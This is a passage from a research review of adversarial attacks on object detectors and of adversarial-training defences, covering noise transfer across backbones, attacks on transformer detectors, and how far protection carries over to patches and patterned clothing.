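The backbone may predict transfer better than the number of stages, judging by results from Winter and colleagues, who do not address the question themselves. Noise generated from the two-stage Faster R-CNN reduced the mAP of FCOS by 96.7% and that of DETR by 93.4%. Neither has a second stage, but both use the same ResNet-50 backbone as Faster R-CNN. The same noise reduced mAP by 77.6% for Mask R-CNN, the other two-stage detector, and by 70.4% for YOLOv3.

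Some targets are harder to fool than others, so it is fairer to compare surrogates on one target at a time. Of the four detectors that the benchmark used only as targets, FCOS and DETR were hurt most by noise from Faster R-CNN, YOLOX by noise from YOLOv3, and DINO by noise from the Swin-based Mask R-CNN. In each case, the most effective surrogate had the same backbone as the target or a related one, but it had the same number of stages only for YOLOX.

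CAA gives a similar result. It lowered the scores of the two unseen ResNet-50 detectors by 41% and 55%, but those of Mask R-CNN, YOLOX and DINO by 16% or less. However, these three detectors also had the highest clean scores, so either backbone or general accuracy could explain the gap.

The benchmark also contains evidence against the backbone explanation. OSFD noise from YOLOv3 reduced FCOS's accuracy by 92.6%, slightly more than it reduced YOLOv3's, although the two detectors have different backbones. The drop for FCOS was only about four points larger when the noise came from a detector with the same backbone as FCOS. Noise from the Swin-based Mask R-CNN reduced the accuracy of each ResNet-50 detector by almost 90%, but reduced DINO's by only 40.2%, even though DINO also has a Swin backbone.

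Backbone family therefore predicts transfer better than the number of stages does, though incompletely. Much of the weakness that OSFD exploits is shared across convolutional backbones. Stronger random noise did little damage in the TransRPN tests, so OSFD's fainter noise is unlikely to do this much damage by its size alone.

### The gap between convolutional and transformer detectors

Winter and colleagues conclude instead that current attacks transfer poorly from convolutional detectors to transformers. Their evidence comes mainly from DINO. DETR processes its features with a transformer but lost as much mAP to OSFD as the convolutional detectors did. Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone lost 77.6% and 85.5% to noise from the two convolutional surrogates.

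DINO is the only detector in the benchmark with both a transformer backbone and a transformer head. It also has the largest version of Swin and the highest clean score, so its resistance could come from its size or training. Patches also transferred less well to the larger YOLOv5 models. Testing DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone, or Mask R-CNN with the larger Swin, would help separate these explanations.

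### When noise fails on the same design

Winter and colleagues left TOG out of their main comparison because its noise did not transfer even between two implementations of YOLOv3. The untargeted attack reduced mAP from 78.72 to 1.88 on the version used to create the noise, but only from 75.84 to 59.47 on the MMDetection version. The vanishing attack reduced mAP to 17.22 on the first version and 66.87 on the second. Both versions have the same backbone design, so a shared design is not enough to guarantee transfer.

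By contrast, in tests by Ding and colleagues, TOG noise generated on Faster R-CNN reduced FCOS from 58.4 to 2.4 mAP. Their tests differed in running TOG for 200 steps with momentum and random resizing, instead of the usual ten plain steps. They also took all their detectors from MMDetection, a software library whose models often prepare images in similar ways. The 2026 benchmark also used only MMDetection detectors, so its transfer figures may be too high for an attacker who does not know what software the target uses.

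AFOG is an even clearer example because the target did not change. Yahn introduced this attack in 2025, and it reduced DETR to 13.23 mAP in the benchmark's own test. AFOG resizes the image before attacking it. When Winter and colleagues returned the attacked images to their original size, the same DETR scored 66.56, compared with 80.3 on clean images, so about four-fifths of the damage had disappeared.

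The surrogate and target are both DETR, so they have the same weaknesses, and this failure must come from the noise. If resizing can hide even a fully shared weakness, a failed transfer between two different detectors cannot show that their weaknesses differ.

### Attacking transformers directly

AFOG also shows what happens when the attacker has full access to a transformer detector. It multiplies the noise $P$ by a learned map $A$, which has one value for each pixel value:

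$$x' = \Pi_{\epsilon}(x + A \odot P)$$

The map starts with every value at 1, and the noise starts with random values. At each step, the attack updates both using the gradient of a combined box and class loss, so the map can strengthen the noise where it does the most damage. According to Yahn, the learned map improved the attack by 15.1% on average.

Yahn tested AFOG on 12 transformer detectors, using COCO images, ten attack steps and a perturbation budget of about 8. The table gives mAP for five of them under the general attack and under a version that tries to make the detector miss every object.

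| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG, vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 |

DETA and AlignDETR resisted the general attack best, but the vanishing version left all 12 detectors at 5.1 mAP or lower. EVA has over a billion parameters, about 26 times as many as DETR, but did no better against the vanishing attack, so size alone evidently does not protect a detector from an attacker with full access.

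The DINO row is the most useful for interpreting the benchmark. DINO with a Swin-L backbone lost 15% to 40% of its mAP to OSFD noise from other detectors, but it lost 87% to AFOG and 96% to its vanishing version. The two tests used different images and scoring rules, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to show that DINO's resistance to transferred noise is not general robustness. NumbOD's direct attack on Deformable DETR supports the same conclusion.

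Yahn also compares AFOG with earlier attacks and presents the result as evidence that the earlier ones are weak against transformers. DETR's remaining mAP was 28.6 with DAG, 24.7 with R-AP and 27.2 with RAD, compared with 4.1 with AFOG. But those three attacks used noise computed on surrogates, while AFOG used DETR's own gradient. The comparison mostly shows how much an attacker gains from full access, even with half the noise budget. It doesn't show how well DAG or RAD would work if computed directly on DETR.

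Low transfer is still useful to a defender whose model is secret, because it limits what an attacker can do with public surrogates. But the defender cannot infer from it whether the model has different weak points or the same ones that the transferred noise failed to reach. AFOG's learned maps are weak evidence that the weak points differ. For the same image, the maps can vary between detectors, and they sometimes highlight unexpected areas, such as the sky above a boat. RAD's relevance maps, though, looked similar across detectors. Both observations come from a few example pictures. They are compatible, because detectors could use the same parts of an object as evidence and still be most sensitive to noise in different places.

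## Whether training against one attack protects against the others

Transfer tests carry noise from one detector to another and leave both detectors unchanged. Adversarial training changes the detector. At each step, the training code attacks the current images and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\theta,y)\Big]$$

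A detector trained against one attack should also resist others that exploit the same weakness, but should gain little protection against those that exploit different ones. Testing for this protection avoids the main problem with transfer, because the attacker can compute new noise on the defended detector instead of relying on old noise to survive resizing. However, training can fail for reasons unrelated to the attacks, such as too few images.

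### One attacked image per task

For each image, Zhang and Wang's training method picks a random starting point within the budget and takes two FGSM steps, each from that point, one to raise the classification loss and one to raise the localisation loss. It then trains on the attacked image with the higher total loss. For example, if the classification step gives a classification loss of 6 and a localisation loss of 1, and the localisation step gives 3 and 2, the detector trains on the first image, because 7 is more than 5.

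Zhang and Wang wanted to keep the two task gradients separate because they believed the gradients conflict, though a single step on the total loss would be simpler. They trained SSD in four ways with a perturbation budget of 8. The table gives mAP on VOC.

| Attack used in training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG | R-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
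| Classification loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Localisation loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Total loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Higher of the two | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

Training on classification attacks alone raised the detector's score under localisation attacks from 0.0 to 32.2, compared with 26.5 for the detector trained on localisation attacks. Localisation training also protected slightly better against classification attacks than classification training did. This pattern suggests that the two weaknesses are related.

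*Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* reports different figures for what appear to be the same two detectors, judging by their identical clean scores. Under a ten-step classification attack, the localisation-trained detector scores 14.6 and the classification-trained one 23.6, so it is less certain that localisation training protects against classification attacks. Classification training still protects better against localisation attacks, with a score of 33.4 compared with 27.9 for localisation training.

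The scores under R-AP, the weakest of the four attacks, are less informative because every kind of training raised them to more than 40. DAG, which attacks class scores, is more informative. Localisation training protected against it much less well than classification training did (17.2 against 28.0). Protection therefore carries over to other attacks, but not completely. All four attacks follow gradients of class scores or boxes, so the test covers a narrow range of attacks.

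The price was high. Classification training lowered the clean score from 72.1 to 46.7, a bigger loss than some attacks in earlier sections caused.

### Weighting the classes equally

In an image with many people and one dog, the people supply most of the loss, so the attack may leave the dog alone and the detector learns little about protecting it. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* corrects this with a class-weighted loss:

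$$L = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j \in c}\big[\min(\ell_{\text{cls},j},\,6)+\min(\ell_{\text{loc},j},\,6)\big]$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes in the image and $n_c$ the number of anchors matched to class $c$. If 90 matched anchors lie on people and 10 on a dog, an ordinary average gives the dog a tenth of the weight, while this one gives it half. The method, called CWAT, also saves time by using each backward pass to compute gradients for both the model's weights and the pixels.

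CWAT improved only slightly on a retrained version of Zhang and Wang's method. On VOC, it scored 22.4 against 22.1 under ten-step classification attacks and 36.7 against 35.1 under localisation attacks, and a version without class weights did slightly better than either. On COCO, whose images contain more objects and classes, CWAT led by one or two points. The paper also reports 50.3 mAP under DAG, but its DAG attack was too weak to be a good test. An undefended SSD still scored 29.1 under it, compared with 0.3 in Zhang and Wang's tests, and an undefended SSD with a ResNet-50 backbone lost only about one point.

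CWAT attacks both losses at once, which Zhang and Wang had advised against. A side experiment in the CWAT paper suggests why this did no harm. When the attack added the two losses without a cap, the trained detector scored 17.3 and 31.0 under the two kinds of attack. With each loss capped at 6, it scored 21.8 and 33.4, close to the 22.1 and 35.1 scored by the retrained version of Zhang and Wang's method. Much of the problem with adding losses may therefore come from one loss growing very large, rather than from gradients pointing in different directions.

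### The same defences under smaller steps

All these results depend on the strength of the test attack. Li, Chen and Hu noticed in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023, final version 2025) that earlier researchers had tested their defences with FGSM or with PGD steps as large as the whole budget. With a budget of 8 and steps of 8, an attack that starts from the clean image can only change a pixel value by −8, 0 or 8. Steps of 2 allow nine different changes and a much finer search. Li, Chen and Hu retested the defences on VOC with 20 steps of 2.

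| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, classification | SSD, localisation | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, classification | Faster R-CNN, localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Higher of the two | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 |
| Class-weighted | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 |
| Total loss | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
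| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | – | – | – |

*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* found that a training step on attacked images tends to raise the loss on clean ones, and vice versa. Its defence, AARD, therefore processes the two kinds of image with different filters. A small network, the discriminator, checks each image for signs of an attack and sets the mixture of filters accordingly. AARD seemed to offer protection with almost no drop in clean accuracy, and its reported score under classification attacks was 41.5 mAP. When Li and colleagues retested it with the published code and weights, changing only the attack's step size, it scored 0.7, below the undefended SSD. They found that the discriminator recognised only large perturbations, so an attack made in several small steps could go undetected.

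The other defences still worked, but about equally well. Zhang and Wang's method scored 19.6 on SSD under classification attacks, and plain training on the total loss scored 20.7. In the original tests, their method had scored nearly 11 points higher than plain training, which was their main practical evidence that conflicting gradients matter. The set-ups differ, since Zhang and Wang trained from scratch and Li and colleagues started from detectors already trained on clean images. The retest doesn't show that the gradients agree, but any conflict was too weak to affect the result of training, which removes the reason for generating a separate attack for each task.

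If anything, this helps the argument for a shared weakness. The conflict fit poorly with that argument because it implied that the two tasks are sensitive to partly opposing changes.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Li and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 backbone that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, rather than the usual backbone trained on clean ImageNet images. They then adversarially trained the whole detector on the total loss, with a lower learning rate for the backbone to preserve what it had learned. The table shows the effect on Faster R-CNN.

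| Backbone at the start | Backbone's learning rate | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From clean ImageNet images | Full | 44.6 | 15.7 | 34.6 |
| From a detector trained on clean VOC images | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
| From attacked ImageNet images | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 | 49.0 |
| From attacked ImageNet images | Zero (frozen) | 61.9 | 28.8 | 47.6 |
| From attacked ImageNet images | A tenth, different optimiser | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

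The full recipe raised the score under classification attacks from 19.0 to 32.2 and under localisation attacks from 40.3 to 51.8. The second and third rows differ only in the starting backbone, which accounts for most of the gain. A detector with an ordinary backbone remained far behind even after ten times as much adversarial training.

The frozen backbone had learned only from attacks on an image classifier, which has no boxes, and it stayed fixed while the rest of the detector trained. Yet it raised the score under localisation attacks by seven points over the second row. Resistance to noise aimed at class labels evidently protects the boxes too, as expected if errors in the shared features affect both tasks.

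The gain nearly disappeared with the new optimiser and the full learning rate, though. The robust backbone scored 21.2 under classification attacks, compared with 20.0 for an ordinary one. Presumably the training overwrote what the backbone had learned.

### Backbones against heads

Li and colleagues also compared changing the backbone with changing everything after it. They applied their recipe to Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, a faster-training relative of DETR, each with two convolutional backbones of similar size, ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt-T. The table gives mAP on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with a budget of 4.

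| Detector | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, classification | ResNet-50, localisation | ConvNeXt-T, clean | ConvNeXt-T, classification | ConvNeXt-T, localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 55.4 | 32.4 | 46.4 |
| FCOS | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 53.8 | 31.7 | 50.8 |
| DN-DETR | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 52.0 | 32.0 | 47.4 |

Under classification attacks, the three designs with a ResNet-50 differ by at most 2.5 points, while the newer backbone adds 4.3 to 6.9. The paper therefore concludes that backbones matter more for robustness than the detection-specific parts. The results under localisation attacks support this less clearly, because the designs differ by about four points and the newer backbone adds 3.6 to 6.4.

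ConvNeXt-T also improved the clean scores, so part of its advantage is better detection in general. A tighter comparison keeps the backbone design fixed and varies its adversarial training on ImageNet. Two versions of ConvNeXt-T trained differently in this way classified 44.4% and 48.8% of images correctly under attack. All three detectors scored two to three points higher under classification attacks with the second version.

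A small experiment on a ResNet-50 classifier suggests that the benefit arises mainly in the early layers of the backbone. Li and colleagues adversarially trained either the earlier or the later half of the layers and froze the other half. Under attack, the classifier was right 38.6% of the time when the earlier half was trained this way and 9.9% when the later half was. Stopping small errors early plausibly works best because they grow as they pass through a network.

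The backbone results are consistent with a weakness in the shared layers, but also with the simpler explanation that better features help with everything. Every detector in these comparisons also had adversarially trained heads. The paper doesn't report results for a robust backbone with ordinary heads or an ordinary backbone with robust heads, which would show how much protection each part provides.

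*LipSSD* comes at the question without choosing an attack at all. It limits how far the features and class scores can move when the image changes:

$$\lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x) \rVert_2 \le K \lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

The design applies the limit to each layer of the backbone and classification head, but not to the box head. Combined with adversarial training on VOC, it scored up to 15 points higher under unseen attacks than an ordinary SSD with the same training. Ordinary adversarial training therefore seems to fail against unseen attacks partly because it leaves the backbone and class scores too sensitive.

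### Training on one attack and testing on four

The attacks in these studies are similar to one another. Winter and colleagues tried a wider range in the 2026 benchmark. They fine-tuned detectors on VOC images altered by one attack and tested them on images altered by the others. The table shows YOLOv3's mAP, with CAA at strength 30 and EBAD at strength 50. For the last row, OSFD altered three-quarters of the training images and EBAD altered the rest.

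| Images used in fine-tuning | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| OSFD and EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Fine-tuning on any attack improved the score under every other attack, though only slightly under Phantom Sponges. Training on OSFD protected against CAA better than training on CAA protected against OSFD. YOLOv3 scored 65.1 under CAA after training on OSFD, almost as high as after training on CAA itself, but only about 50 under OSFD after training on CAA or EBAD. The difference was larger for Faster R-CNN, which scored 65.5 under CAA after training on OSFD but 38.0 under OSFD after training on CAA.

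Training against OSFD may have protected more widely because OSFD attacks features, while CAA and EBAD attack labels. If labels and boxes both depend on weak features, training against a feature attack should protect against more kinds of attack. The size of the noise does not explain the difference, because EBAD changed pixels by up to 50, far more than OSFD did. However, the comparison includes only one feature attack, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

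Training against Phantom Sponges gave little protection against other attacks. The attack adds the same noise to every image, so the detector can learn to ignore that one pattern. On Faster R-CNN, this training raised the score under OSFD only from 3.6 to 7.9.

Training on the mixture gave the best average over the four attacks in the table, 67.7, compared with 63.3 for OSFD alone, the best single attack to train on. Training on EBAD alone was still 1.2 points better against EBAD. The mixture used no extra photographs, because each one appeared in only one version.

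These figures probably overstate the protection. Winter and colleagues do not say that they recomputed the attacks on the fine-tuned detectors, and judging by the scores, they appear not to have. Fine-tuning on clean images alone raised YOLOv3's score under a weaker version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7, and the OSFD-trained detector scored slightly higher under a weaker version of CAA than on clean images. Both results make sense if the test noise was made for the original detector. The table would then show resistance to that noise, and an attacker with access to the new weights could do more damage.

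### Patches and patterned clothing

Faint noise and printed patterns are subject to different limits, so whether protection against one carries over to the other is a harder test. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors on both at once. The method places a patch in about half of the objects' boxes, at a random position so that the detector can't use the patch to locate the box. It divides each patch into 64 squares, keeps the half with the largest gradients, and changes their pixel values by up to 64. It also adds noise of up to 4 over the whole image.

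They then attacked the trained detectors with the patch from Thys and colleagues and with two clothing patterns, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, which cover most of the body. The tests were digital, and each attack was made with full access to the defended detector. The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision in detecting people.

| Training | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
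| Whole-image noise | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Patches and noise, squares chosen by gradient | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

(Two other tables in the paper give 63.3 instead of 60.2 for AdvTexture.)

The second row shows the detector from the backbone study, which was never trained on patches. It resisted both clothing patterns better than ten defences that did not use adversarial training, most of them designed to counter patches. This is good evidence that faint noise and clothing patterns exploit some shared weakness.

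Training on patches alone did not protect even against patches. So when training against one attack fails to protect against another, the two attacks do not necessarily exploit different weaknesses. Li and colleagues also found that larger training patches could make things worse, and they suspect that such patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

Other patch studies also found that the protection was narrow. According to *AdROD* (2026), which proposes a defence for driving systems, attacks on cars still succeeded more than half the time against a detector adversarially trained on stop signs. A detector trained on people did even worse when both the object class and the patch type changed. After their repeated rounds of attack and retraining, Bayer and colleagues concluded that adversarial training alone does not harden a detector enough against such patches.

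### Does the need for mixtures count against a single mechanism?

Training against a mixture of attacks gave the best results in both the 2026 benchmark and PBCAT. This suggests that the attacks don't all exploit the same weakness, because if they did, training against a single attack might be enough.

That expectation is too strong, because attacks can work through the same layers but use different patterns of noise. Suppose a backbone overreacts to 100 patterns. One attack uses patterns 1 to 60, and another uses 41 to 100. Training against the first attack stops the backbone from overreacting to 60 patterns, but the second attack can still use the other 40. Training against both attacks covers all 100. If OSFD uses most of the patterns that EBAD uses and many others, training against OSFD would protect against EBAD better than the reverse, as in the benchmark.

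So the need for mixtures of attacks rules out only the narrow claim that all attacks push the features in the same few directions. The shared layers could still have a broader weakness that any one attack only partly covers. This broader claim is harder to refute because it is consistent with almost any degree of partial protection. Cross-protection might also occur because training on any strong noise makes the whole network less sensitive, including the heads, and so protects against attacks that act on different parts of it.

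PBCAT's results on other detectors are harder to explain by the backbone alone. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on FCOS and DN-DETR, apparently starting from the same robust ResNet-50. Whole-image noise training raised FCOS's score under AdvTexture from 0.0 to 30.1 but lowered its score under the patch attack from 53.9 to 29.9. On DN-DETR, it raised the score under the patch attack from 2.4 to 23.5 but left both clothing patterns almost completely effective. If the backbones did start out the same, the difference must come from the rest of the detector or from how training changed the backbone.
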